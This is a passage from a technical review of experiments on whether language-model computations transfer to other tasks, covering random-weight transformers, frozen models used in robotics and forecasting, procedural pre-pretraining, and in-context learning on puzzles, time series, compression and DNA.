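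With vectors of 1,024 numbers, the random transformers reached 100 percent accuracy on four tasks: adding numbers modulo 199, adding ten-digit decimal numbers, judging whether brackets were balanced, and finding the value that had followed a given marker earlier in the sequence. A fully trained LSTM of the same width got only 53 percent on decimal addition. With vectors of 16 numbers, the random transformers' accuracy fell to 1.3 percent on modular addition and 7.5 percent on the marker task.

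The marker task is the one induction heads are good at, and Zhong and Andreas found attention patterns in the random network that resembled them. In the first layer, each value attended to its marker, and in the second, the final marker attended to the value that belonged to it. So finding attention like an induction head's in a network that solves a copying task is not in itself evidence that training on text produced the heads.

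Zhong and Andreas propose that random weights can add numbers because a wide random network computes many different functions, depending on which directions its internal vectors point in. Training the input vectors selects a small set of directions, a subspace, in which the network already happens to compute the right function, and the output layer reads off the answer. If so, random networks should fail when a task needs many directions at once. To test this, the researchers trained only the embeddings of a random transformer of width 512 to make it imitate smaller random transformers. It imitated those with 12-dimensional vectors fairly well, but the error rose sharply at 16 dimensions and again at 32.

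Random networks also did worse than fully trained ones on tasks that require a lot of stored information. In a test of memorising random associations between pairs of numbers and a third number, a fully trained two-layer network got 80.5 percent right and a random one got 4.5 percent. In a test on simple children's stories, a random network with about ten million trainable weights predicted the next token only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The random network's sentences were mostly grammatical and stayed with the same character, but they made little sense.

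*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (August 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about how the weights are drawn, a suitable prompt can make even a transformer with random embeddings and a random output layer reproduce a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. This standard statistical method predicts the value for a new input by averaging the values of known examples, giving more weight to similar ones. The theorem covers what prompting can achieve in principle, not how well an ordinary prompt would do.

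These results don't support any version of the hypothesis, because they point to the architecture as the source of the performance. Comparison with random weights is therefore essential whenever a frozen language model solves a new task, especially if the task is a small algorithm.

### From Wikipedia to simulated robots

Numendil's LessWrong post began from reports of transfer to offline reinforcement learning. The main one is *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Reid, Yamada and Gu, 2022), which builds on the Decision Transformer. The Decision Transformer treats a recording of behaviour as a sequence. At each moment the sequence contains the total reward still to come, the state of the environment and the action taken, and the transformer learns to predict the action. To get good behaviour after training, the user enters a high value for the reward still to come.

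Reid and colleagues trained a transformer with three layers and vectors of 128 numbers on Wikipedia articles, then trained all of its weights on recordings of three simulated robots. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert behaviour, it averaged 78.3 over nine datasets. GPT-2 trained on the same recordings averaged 80.1, and the Decision Transformer, which starts from random weights, averaged 74.7. The small Wikipedia-trained model also trained on the recordings several times faster than the Decision Transformer, taking 43 minutes instead of 3 hours and 14 minutes on one robot, though the two models were run with different code.

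ImageGPT has the same architecture as GPT-2 but learned to predict the pixels of images. It averaged only 3.7, so weights from the wrong kind of data can be far worse than random ones, even when further training can change them all. When Reid and colleagues froze the Wikipedia weights and trained only the layers around them, scores fell by 19 to 39 percent, depending on the robot. The researchers suggest that producing actions requires more adaptation than sorting images into classes. The test had no frozen network with random weights for comparison, so it doesn't measure how much the language training contributed to the remaining scores. Overall, the results favoured the view that language training provides a good starting point rather than a computation that works unchanged.

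Reid and colleagues thought the gain might reflect a structure shared by language and behaviour. A group at New York University tested this in *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Instead of Wikipedia, they pre-trained on the output of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain had 100 states and randomly chosen transition probabilities, with no connection to robots or language. They used twelve datasets, with twenty runs on each, and reported scores at the end of training, whereas Reid and colleagues had reported the best score reached during it.

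| Training before the robot data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 67.7 |
| Wikipedia | 69.9 |
| Independent random tokens | 71.3 |
| Markov chain, 100 states | 73.6 |

Training on Markov chain data gave a better score than training on Wikipedia, with a quarter as many training steps. Chains with a longer memory did no better, at 73.0 for two steps and 71.8 for five. The score for independent random tokens is the most informative, because that data has no sequential pattern to learn. Every token is equally likely whatever came before, so the best a network can do is give each of the 100 tokens a probability of one percent. If a network improves after such training, the improvement cannot come from a learned mechanism for processing sequences.

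The effect isn't limited to transformers. The group also pre-trained the networks of another method, Conservative Q-Learning, on synthetic data. These are plain MLPs with no attention that process one state and action at a time. Their average score rose from 78.0 to 85.6. The researchers think it unlikely that learned features transferred, and suspect that the early training makes later optimisation smoother. This fits the weakest form of the starting-point version, in which the weights are easier to train but contain nothing that the new task uses. Wikipedia's gain of 2.2 points is no longer evidence that it helps for a different reason than random tokens do, though it still could.

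### Language layers in vision encoders and forecasters

A language model's layers can also serve as one part of a larger network. In *Frozen Transformers in Language Models Are Effective Visual Encoder Layers*, Pang, Xie and colleagues (2023) inserted a single transformer block, usually the last one from Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, near the end of an image-classification network. They froze the block, added a trainable layer on each side to match vector sizes, and trained everything else from scratch. They also removed the block's position information and the mask that stops a token from attending to later ones, so it ran under conditions quite unlike those it was trained in.

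Accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rose in all three sizes of network tested, for instance from 80.1 to 80.7 percent in one and from 80.6 to 81.7 percent in another. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers, the largest network's accuracy rose from 23.4 to 26.9 percent. Gains were similarly small in recognising actions in video and answering questions about pictures. They were smaller still in predicting the paths of vehicles, and results were mixed on one of the two datasets of three-dimensional shapes. Blocks from other positions and from another language model, OPT, also helped.

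Pang and colleagues propose that the block picks out the tokens that matter and amplifies their effect. They observe that networks with the block respond more strongly to the relevant parts of an image. Selecting informative tokens would be a reusable computation, so this result somewhat favours the toolkit version. However, the gains are small, and the surrounding network could have learned during training to feed the block inputs that suited it. Pang and colleagues report that extra capacity alone does not explain the improvement, but their main results compare networks with and without the added block. The experiments on random transformers suggest that a comparison with the same block before any training would be more demanding.

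In forecasting, researchers have tested the effect of removing the language model. Several forecasting methods convert a series of measurements into vectors, rather than writing the numbers into a prompt, then pass the vectors through a pretrained language model and train an output layer to predict the next values. *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?* (Tan, Merrill and colleagues, 2024) examined three of these methods. OneFitsAll freezes GPT-2's attention heads and MLP layers, much as Lu and colleagues did. Time-LLM uses a frozen LLaMA, and CALF adapts GPT-2 with a small number of added weights. For each method, Tan and colleagues built one version with no language model, one that replaced it with a single new attention layer, and one that replaced it with a single new transformer block. They trained these versions on 13 datasets, including electricity use, road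 traffic, weather and influenza cases.

With two measures of error per dataset, there were 26 comparisons for each method. A replacement had the lowest error in all 26 for Time-LLM, in 22 for CALF and in 19 for OneFitsAll. These counts somewhat overstate the replacements' advantage, because there were three of them against one original. If all four versions were equally good, a replacement would come first in about three-quarters of the comparisons, or 19 or 20 of the 26, so the OneFitsAll count shows no difference in either direction. The Time-LLM result is also weaker than it looks, because Tan and colleagues' rerun of that method had a higher squared error than its original paper reported on all eight datasets they share. On six of the eight, the originally published error is lower than that of any replacement. Small differences in set-up may matter here as much as the learning rate did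 for frozen GPT-2.

Even on a cautious reading, the language models added little or nothing to the forecasts and made the methods much larger. CALF, for example, has 180 million parameters with its language model and 8 million without it. Tan and colleagues replaced the pretrained weights with random ones and found no effect on the forecasts. The language models also gave no advantage when only a tenth of the training data was available, although a good starting point should help most when data is scarce. For these methods, the results support neither the toolkit version nor the starting-point version.

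It is less clear what these results imply about language models in general. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the order of the input values, the forecasts hardly got worse, so the models were making little use of the order. A language model might have an excellent mechanism for handling sequences and still not improve a forecast that barely depends on the order of the data.

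## Models trained on abstract sequences before language

Experiments with frozen language models test whether something learned from text works elsewhere. If a mechanism is useful whatever the subject, a network should also be able to learn it from meaningless sequences and then use it on language. Researchers have tested this by briefly training a new network on procedural data (sequences generated by a simple algorithm) and then training it on text as usual. They call the first stage pre-pretraining or procedural pretraining.

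Better results on text would not be enough to show that a mechanism transferred, because training first on random tokens also helped with robot control. If a learned computation causes the gain, the gain should disappear when the sequences have no structure, or when the weights are rearranged but keep their sizes.

The method comes from linguistics. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, building on their work from 2020, trained a GPT-2-sized network on a formal language with a single structural principle. They then trained it on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque, and measured the principle's usefulness by how well the network predicted that language. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used formal languages to reduce the amount of text needed for training. A network with a billion weights reached the same loss on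 natural language with 33 percent fewer tokens. Because loss falls slowly late in training, a small improvement in loss can correspond to a large saving in tokens. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, put the gain at about 0.6 percent of the loss. Hu and colleagues also report that attention heads acquired on the formal language remained crucial to the network's performance on syntax tests, which is closer to direct evidence of reuse than a lower loss is.

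### How the data are made

A stack is a memory in which the last item added is the first to come off. In the stack task, a number means "put this on top" and P means "remove the top item". In the sequence 4 7 P 2 9 P, 4 and then 7 go on the stack, and the first P removes the 7. Then 2 and 9 go on, and the last P removes the 9. This leaves 2 on top of 4, so the network must answer 2 4. The numbers are arbitrary symbols, and only the answer counts towards the loss.

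A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change at once according to the same rule. Under Rule 110, a cell that is 0 takes the value of its right-hand neighbour. A cell that is 1 becomes 0 if both its neighbours are 1, and otherwise stays 1. If everything beyond the ends counts as 0, the row 0111010 becomes 1101110. The network reads one row and must predict the next.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a new rule for every sequence so that the language model could not store a single fixed rule in its weights. Each rule is a tiny neural network with random weights that determines a cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The grid has 12 by 12 cells, each with ten possible states, and each block of four cells becomes one token. To predict the next grid, the language model has to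 infer the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers kept only sequences that the compression program gzip could not shrink to half their size, which removed the most regular ones.

The data can also come from real-world sources. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) compares grammars and automata with music and protein sequences, using random numbers as the baseline.

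### Different sequences teach different skills

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained very small transformers (two layers, vectors of 16 numbers) first on one kind of procedural data and then on a simple task. In the recall task, often called needle in a haystack, the network reads 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and must give the value paired with it. In reversed addition, the digits run from last to first, so the network reads them in the order needed for carrying. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

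| First-stage data | Recall | Addition | Reversed addition | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 59.1 | 76.4 | 82.7 |
| Nested brackets, 4 types | 98.3 | 52.7 | 35.7 | 56.3 |
| Nested brackets, 16 types | 96.9 | 87.8 | 83.5 | 95.5 |
| Brackets that may cross, 4 types | 7.3 | 54.5 | 87.8 | 61.0 |
| Stack | 55.2 | 62.3 | 34.9 | 21.3 |
| Rule 110 | 10.5 | 69.6 | 91.1 | 76.9 |

Training first on nested brackets raised recall from about 10 percent to 98 percent, but training first on brackets that may cross, as in ([)], did not help. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the tokens within the best training sequences, recall was again about 10 percent. Some first stages hurt performance; the stack task, for instance, cut sorting accuracy from 82.7 percent to 21.3 percent. Training first on sixteen types of bracket improved results on all four tasks, so the skills are not completely separate.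 However, results on reversed addition varied so much between runs that the smaller differences on that task mean little.

Recall started low partly because the network was small, since even Zhong and Andreas's random transformers could do a similar task when their vectors were long enough. Training on brackets helped a network that was nearly too small for the task, and larger networks may not need it.

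To check whether the scale of the weights explained the gains, Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of the best network for each task. Accuracy fell from 98.9 to 17.2 percent on recall and from 87.8 to 61.0 percent on addition, which erased almost all of both gains. On sorting, it fell only from 98.7 to 94.2 percent, still well above the baseline of 82.7. The arrangement of the weights was therefore essential to the gains on recall and addition, but most of the gain on sorting could have come from a better spread of weight values, which is consistent with the weakest form of the starting-point version.

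For real text and code, Jiang and colleagues used larger networks and other procedures: sorting a list, removing duplicates from it, and merging two lists without duplicates. About two million tokens of this procedural data, 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the later training data, were enough to improve results on web text, program code and mathematics problems. With a suitable amount of procedural data, the networks needed only 55 percent of the web text, 67 percent of the code or 86 percent of the mathematics to reach the usual loss. In the largest network, which had 1.3 billion weights, procedural training lowered perplexity on web text from 28.8 to 27.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and a value of 28 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens.

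### Automata compared with more text

Lee and colleagues trained larger networks, with 400 million to 3 billion weights. Training first on 164 million automaton tokens lowered perplexity on text by up to 6 percent, and by 8.6 percent in their best 400-million-weight network. The automata also led to 5 percent lower perplexity than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, nearly ten times as much data.

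In the 1.6-billion-weight network, a first stage on educational text left perplexity at 14.66, the same as with no first stage, while automata lowered it to 13.82. The text may have been at a disadvantage, though. Stern and colleagues write that earlier studies, including the one that made this comparison, reset the optimiser (the part of the training program that sets each step using a record of earlier ones) between stages. They found that doing so between two stages of text made the final loss worse.

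Benchmark gains were mostly small. The share of school mathematics problems that the network solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. Performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, did not improve significantly. On BigBench-Lite, a mix of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 percent. With a single attempt, it was 15.0 percent, slightly below the 15.4 percent for the network without a first stage.

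Lee and colleagues found that the basic statistics of the automaton-trained weights account for almost none of the gain. Random weights with the same statistics gave a perplexity of 17.77, compared with 17.83 for an ordinary start and 16.32 for the automaton-trained weights. But Stern and colleagues found a problem with the baseline network. They repeated the experiment with 400 million weights and got a gain of 5.4 percent. They then reduced the spread of the random numbers in the initial token vectors from 1 to 0.02. This change alone improved the baseline by 9.0 percent, and the automaton-trained network no longer did better. Both networks receive new token vectors when language training begins, so the automaton stage may mainly have helped the network cope with vectors that started out too large. Stern and colleagues did not retune the amount of automaton data for the new setting in this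 experiment.

In their other experiments, which included such tuning, a first stage of training on automata or brackets still helped when the network had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text to learn from, but not when it had a billion. When the first stage had to share a fixed amount of computation with the text, it never gave a lower loss on text than using all the computation on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The researchers did not test the list tasks that Jiang and colleagues used, so the gains from those tasks still need the same check.

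### Why a stack helps and a queue does not

Loss on text is an average over all tokens, so an improvement in one narrow skill may barely change it. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) looked for such an improvement on questions that take several steps to answer. They trained networks of 135 and 360 million weights on the stack task, then on educational web text, and finally on about 20,000 questions with the relevant passages supplied. The stack data added only about one percent to the pretraining tokens.

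Their score, F1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. In the smaller network, the stack stage raised it from 38.1 to 42.0 on MuSiQue, the question set with the largest gain. It rose from 41.3 to 43.5 on HotpotQA and from 50.4 to 51.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The larger network also improved on the first two sets but not on the third, and this result comes from a single pretraining run. Loss on text was about the same in the smaller network and slightly worse in the larger one, so Stern and colleagues' main measure would have shown no benefit.

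Networks that began with the stack task did better on every type of chain question in the three sets. In a chain question, each step needs the answer to the one before. For example, to answer "Where was the director of this film born?", one must find the director before looking up the birthplace. The networks showed no consistent gain on questions that compare or combine separate facts, such as which of two films is older.

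An artificial task called Depo measures the same skill more precisely. The network reads ten connections that form a circle, listed in random order, and must name the point a given number of steps, up to four, beyond another. Shinnick and colleagues tested small four-layer networks that had already trained on language. Those that had trained on the stack task first reached near-perfect accuracy at every distance, while those trained only on language still could not answer correctly at four steps. When the researchers skipped the language stage and compared twelve kinds of procedural data, networks trained on the stack task learned fastest.

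Shinnick and colleagues then replaced the stack with a queue, in which P removes the oldest item instead of the newest. The sequence 4 7 P 2 9 P leaves 2 9 instead of 2 4. Only the answer changes, but networks trained on the queue first did worse on the question sets than networks with no first stage. They also did badly on Depo, though their loss on text was similar.

A possible reason is that a queue allows an easier method, though these experiments don't test this. A queue's final contents depend only on how many removals there were, so a network can count the Ps, skip that many items from the front and copy the rest. In a stack, each P removes the most recent item still there, much as a closing bracket matches the latest open one, so the position of each P matters. This explanation fits a further control, in which the researchers kept the stack but listed its final contents in random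 order. Most of the benefit remained, so it seems to come from tracking the stack rather than from writing out the answer in the right order.

As in the earlier studies, weight sizes alone were not enough. Random weights with the same mean and spread as the stack-trained ones helped only slightly on Depo, as did the stack-trained weights in shuffled order. This control included no language training between stack training and Depo, so it doesn't show that the arrangement of weights survives training on billions of tokens of text.

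The timing also mattered. A stack stage before the text gave the largest gain, one in the middle gave a smaller gain, and one after the text gave none at any learning rate tested. At the highest rate, the late stage cut the MuSiQue score from 38.1 to 23.6, and at the lowest it left the score almost unchanged at 37.9. Late stack training at the high rate may have overwritten what the network had learned about language. That wouldn't explain why a stage in the middle, with plenty of text still to come, helped less than one at the start. Adding three more stack stages during the text raised two of the three scores and lowered the other.

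### Attention heads or MLP layers

Two of these groups tested which part of the network is responsible for the benefit by keeping some of the first-stage weights and replacing the rest with new random ones. They reached different answers for natural language. Jiang and colleagues got the best results when they kept only the MLP layers. The network then needed 42 percent of the web text to match the usual loss, compared with 55 percent when they kept everything. For Java code without documentation, keeping only the attention heads worked better. Lee and colleagues found that replacing the attention heads did the most harm on both web text and code, and that replacing the MLP layers helped on web text.

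The difference may come from the first-stage data. A network has to compare many earlier grids to infer an automaton's rule, which gives the attention heads a lot to learn. Sorting or merging short lists may place different demands on the network. The networks differed too, so neither result refutes the other. Jiang and colleagues find their result puzzling, because many researchers think that MLP layers store facts, and procedural data contains no facts about the world. Only attention heads can copy from earlier positions, so the MLP layers must have helped with language in some other way.

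On the small recall task, which trained weights helped depended on the training data. After training on copying sequences, models scored 99.0 percent when they kept only the attention heads but 18.8 percent when they kept all the weights, so the trained MLP layers evidently interfered. After training on four types of bracket, models scored 98.3 percent with all the weights, 11.6 percent with only the attention heads, and 8.7 percent with only the MLP layers, so the best-known result in this literature depends on both parts together.

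Lee and colleagues also gave networks a random sequence twice in a row and looked for heads with the attention pattern of induction heads. One percent of the heads in untrained networks passed their threshold. In networks trained on automata, roughly a fifth of all heads passed, 22 times as many. Training on data without meaning can therefore produce part of the machinery that Elhage and colleagues found in models trained on text. But the test measured only where the heads attend, not whether they copy the tokens they attend to. Because the comparison was with untrained networks, it also cannot explain why automata would prepare a network better than text does.

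### One mechanism or several

Training first on the stack task helps with chains of lookups but hurts sorting, and training first on a very similar queue task does not help at all. Lee and colleagues found that fairly simple automata were best for code and more complex ones for web text. If a single mechanism were responsible, a first stage that trained it would probably help with most tasks. Each procedure may train only a fragment of one large mechanism, but several separate computations would explain the results more simply.

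Jiang and colleagues provide more direct evidence for separate parts. They combined the attention heads of a network that had learned to remove duplicates with the MLP layers of one that had learned Rule 110, then trained the combination on each of the four small tasks in the table above. The combined network averaged 89.3 percent, compared with 57.4 for networks with no first stage and 80.6 for those that kept only the attention heads from the duplicates task. Parts first trained separately could therefore complement each other, which fits the toolkit version.

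These results don't exclude the starting-point version, because every weight could change during the later training. Stern and colleagues found that networks began to lose their ability to predict brackets, automata or code as soon as training switched to text. Mixing the same data into every batch prevented this loss but did not significantly improve results on text. In Shinnick and colleagues' experiments, the advantage on questions lasted through billions of tokens of text. A network might have kept the computation that tracked stack sequences even if it forgot how to predict them, or it might have lost that computation after using it to learn chains of lookups sooner. Shinnick and colleagues did not trace what happened to the weights, so their results fit either account.

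All of these networks are small. The largest had 3 billion weights and trained on 98 billion tokens of text, while leading models train on trillions. The advantage that Stern and colleagues saw with little text was gone by a billion tokens. By then, the networks may have learned the same computations from the text, as the general-mechanism hypothesis would predict. Lee and colleagues found weak evidence for such an overlap. Early in training, a network trained only on web text became better at predicting automaton sequences, and one trained only on automata became better at predicting text, but performance on the two kinds of data diverged as training continued.

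## Learning non-language patterns from the prompt alone

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained at least part of the network for the new task, so that training could explain some of the success. Prompting avoids this problem because the weights stay fixed, but it is still unclear whether a model succeeds through a general computation or through one of many narrow rules for the kinds of pattern that occur in web text.

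### Grid puzzles and list operations

In 2023, Mirchandani and colleagues tested language models on 800 grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The best model solved 85, while a brute-force search over hand-designed grid operations solved 130.

Language models had often scored close to zero on these puzzles, which Mirchandani and colleagues attribute to formatting. If the digits have no spaces between them, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) may turn "86" into a single token, whose vector need not resemble those of "8" and "6". Changing 8686 into 6868 then no longer looks like a swap of two symbols. Even a perfect swapping mechanism would fail on such input, so a low score can result from the encoding rather than a lack of ability.

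To get puzzles that no model could have memorised, the researchers also generated list transformations at random by combining operations such as reversing, swapping and repeating. The model that did best on the grids, text-davinci-003, got 75 percent right with ordinary numbers and 58 percent with random tokens instead. The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the length of the list and the number of operations, as the following percentages show.

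| Task | Ordinary numbers | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens, one operation | 100 | 92 |
| 8 tokens, three operations | 95 | 62 |
| 32 tokens, plain copying | 100 | 83 |
| 32 tokens, one operation | 74 | 40 |
| 32 tokens, three operations | 32 | 13 |

Accuracy with random tokens should have been close to zero if the model had only rules about digits, and should not have dropped if its computation ignored what the symbols were. Changing the symbols reduced accuracy much less for copying than for transforming a long list, which fits the toolkit version if some of the tools are more general than others.

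For comparison, the researchers ran DreamCoder, a system that searches for a short program consistent with the examples. When they gave it the exact operations behind the tasks, it found such a program for 76 percent of them, averaged over the same lengths and numbers of operations. When they gave it general-purpose list operations instead, it found one for 56 percent. The language model came close to 76 percent without being given a list of operations.

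Even randomly chosen tokens appear in a model's training data. Mirchandani and colleagues ran a stricter test on a version of PaLM with 8 billion weights, using randomly generated vectors that the model had never received. A prompt might show "5, 6, 6, 5" and then "7, 8, 8," for the model to complete with 7, except with a new vector in place of each number. The model did about as well as with real tokens when the new vectors had the same mean and spread as the real ones, but worse when the researchers doubled the spread. This behavior is close to using the template with slots that Shanahan and Mitchell had looked for, although these tasks require the model to fill only one slot, by copying.

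### Continuing curves and controlling simple systems

Mirchandani and colleagues also asked language models to continue a sine wave. They rounded its values to whole numbers from 0 to 100, because each was a single token. Given three or five periods of the wave, several models continued it almost perfectly, and larger models made smaller errors. A model can continue a plain sine wave by copying values from one period back, but the models could also continue a wave whose swings kept growing, which requires values that have not yet appeared in the prompt. The researchers note that standard regression would handle these curves easily, so the result is interesting because a language model can do it at all.

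For control tasks, researchers filled the prompt with earlier attempts, each preceded by its score. They then wrote a score higher than any so far and let the model continue with a new attempt. In one task, CartPole, a cart must move left and right to keep a pole upright. After 100 random attempts, the average time the pole stayed up increased over the next 100, and text-davinci-003 found the back-and-forth movement that balances it. On a nine-by-nine grid, the same model consistently found a route to a hidden goal within 50 attempts, while some smaller models tended to repeat mediocre routes.

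Some of this learning took place outside the network. In the grid task, the surrounding program kept the best attempts and sorted them by score. In a third task, which involved moving a marker to a cup, the researchers found that the order of the attempts was crucial. Attempts arranged from worst to best formed a rising series, and the model could do well by continuing it.

### Forecasting and regression

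In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to real measurements. They wrote each series as digits, had GPT-3 or Meta's LLaMA-2 continue it about 20 times, and took the median of the continuations as the forecast. They compared these forecasts with those of other methods, including the standard statistical model ARIMA and several neural networks trained on the series being forecast. On each of three benchmark collections (29 datasets in total), a language model had the lowest or second-lowest average error.

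The encoding mattered here too. GPT-3's tokenizer splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, so Gruver and colleagues put spaces between the digits to give each one its own token. This improved GPT-3's forecasts but made LLaMA-2's worse, because LLaMA-2's tokenizer already separates digits and the spaces only added unnecessary characters.

These results seem to contradict those of Tan and colleagues, who found that removing the language model from a forecasting method did not make its forecasts worse. But those methods gave the language model vectors, whereas Gruver and colleagues gave theirs ordinary digits. A language model's ability to continue a series might depend on receiving input in a form that appeared in its training data. The datasets and comparison methods also differed, so this is only one possible explanation. *Can Slow-thinking LLMs Reason Over Time?* (2025) adds that prompted models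 may not perform as well as fine-tuned ones, especially on specialised series.

Gruver and colleagues attribute the forecasts to a preference for simple, repetitive continuations. To test this, they generated noisy values of $x + \cos(x)$ and used another program to fit formulas of increasing complexity to the first part of the series. GPT-3 gave the highest probability to continuations from formulas that balanced accuracy and simplicity. It was less reliable when a series combined two patterns. The researchers point out that a network that can copy or add in one pass may not be able to do both in the same pass. This may be because copying and adding are separate computations that must share a limited number of layers.

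Regression tests a different skill from continuing a sequence, because the examples have no meaningful order. In *From Words to Numbers*, Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024) put 50 input-output pairs into the prompt and asked for the output for a new input. In one task, the output depended linearly on only one of three input variables. The average errors over 100 runs were as follows.

| Method | Average error |
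|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Claude 3 Opus did nearly as well as a method that assumes a straight line. Beating the last two methods is less impressive, because they approximate a line by a series of steps and need many examples to do it well. Vacareanu and colleagues also used standard settings for all the conventional methods.

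Eight of the ten best methods on a wavy curve that the researchers invented for the test were language models. Language models performed poorly when the function came from a neural network with random weights, although they generally still did better than simple guesses such as the average of the examples. Their advantage seems limited to relationships with a short formula, which fits Gruver and colleagues' explanation. One would also expect this limit in a model that has read a lot of mathematics.

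### Compressing images and speech

A model that predicts data well can also compress it, using arithmetic coding. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used this to test language models on photographs and recorded speech. They cut the data into pieces of 2,048 bytes and compressed each piece separately, so the model had to pick up any regularities within a single piece. For the photographs, each byte was the brightness of one pixel. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better. The conventional compression programs had an advantage because they worked on the whole dataset at once.

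| Compressor | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| gzip | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| LZMA2 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| PNG (made for images) | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Transformer with 3.2 million weights, Wikipedia only | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 53.4 | 23.1 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 43.4 | 16.4 |

Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed both kinds of data better than the programs designed for them. These figures exclude the model's size. If the weights of Llama 2 count as part of the compressed file, a gigabyte of photographs grows to more than 14 times its original size. A model this large is useless for compressing so little data, but counting its weights doesn't change what it can predict.

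The small transformer compressed Wikipedia text to 17 percent of its size, compared with 32.3 percent for gzip, but it more than doubled the size of the photographs and the speech. Learning to predict text well is therefore not enough to predict other data. The larger models differ from the small one in both model size and the variety of their training text, and Delétang and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Compressing photographs and speech well also doesn't require anything very abstract. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and a sound wave changes gradually, so a model could save many bits just by predicting that each value will be close to the previous ones.

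### A model trained on DNA

All of these models learned from human writing, so their ability to learn from a prompt might come from something peculiar to language. Researchers have suggested, for example, that models acquire it from parallel phrases in text or from the way sentences are built from reusable parts. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in DNA, and compared it with the base models of Alibaba's Qwen3 language model family. The largest models in the two families took similar amounts of computation to train.

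Both families had to work out rules for strings of eight bits. Of the 100 rules, 30 were simple operations, such as reversing the string or flipping every bit, and 70 were combinations of two. Suppose the rule is to flip every bit, with A standing for 0 and C for 1. Then the string 01011100 and its answer 10100011 become ACACCCAACACAAACC, followed by another letter, say G, to mark the end of the example. Nothing separates the question from its answer. For Qwen3, two random digits replaced A and C. The assignment of symbols changed in every trial, and the string in the final question never appeared among the examples. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of examples, with standard errors of about two to four points.

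| Model | 1 example | 8 | 32 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.4 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.5 | 19.6 | 27.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 25.5 | 33.8 |
| Evo2, 1 billion | 13.1 | 18.2 | 23.8 | 30.8 |
| Evo2, 7 billion | 14.5 | 22.6 | 29.8 | 41.0 |
| Evo2, 40 billion | 15.0 | 21.6 | 28.9 | 41.1 |

In both families, accuracy rose by a roughly similar amount each time the number of examples doubled. The average gain per doubling was 3.7 points for the largest Evo2 model and 2.8 for the largest Qwen3 model, and later doublings tended to add more than early ones. Breslow and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that always gives the most common answer among the examples. The baseline did not improve with more examples, and every model had overtaken it by 128 examples, so the models must have learned to take the input into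 account.

In a second experiment, which used real DNA, Evo2 had to decide whether a 251-nucleotide sequence was a promoter, a region where a cell starts to read a gene. With one example, the version with 7 billion weights was right 48.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 63.6 percent with 16 examples and 68.6 percent with 256. Shuffling the labels of the 16 examples lowered accuracy to 50.2 percent, so the model was using the pairing of sequences and labels.

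These results suggest that in-context learning doesn't require human language, though it may still require certain statistical properties that language happens to have. DNA also contains repeated sequences and recurring motifs, and the burstiness that Chan and colleagues found to be important could occur in both. Breslow and colleagues accept this possibility but favour the explanation that in-context learning results from compressing any data rich in patterns. Two kinds of data are not enough to establish this broader claim. Evo2 combines attention with convolutional layers, so the result doesn't depend on a pure transformer.

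Evo2 and Qwen3 both learn from examples, but they may not do it in the same way, since they were good at different things. With 128 examples, the largest Evo2 model flipped every bit correctly in five of eight trials, and the largest Qwen3 model did so in none. Qwen3 was better at shifting the string by one place and at rules that depend on counting, such as whether there are more zeros than ones. With only eight trials per rule, individual differences are uncertain. Breslow and colleagues suggest that Evo2 may be poor at shifts because single-letter shifts are very rare in DNA, where they can destroy a whole protein. If they are right, each model's skills reflect the regularities of its training data, which a toolkit explains more easily than one mechanism that all data would produce.

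### Familiar patterns and unfamiliar rules

The language models may have done well because similar patterns occur in web text. Gruver and colleagues included series that could not have been in the training data, and Vacareanu and colleagues invented new functions and also tested Falcon 40B, whose training data is public. The models are therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but they may still have trained on the same type of problem. This is less of a concern for Evo2, because the genomes it was trained on don't contain puzzles about strings of bits.

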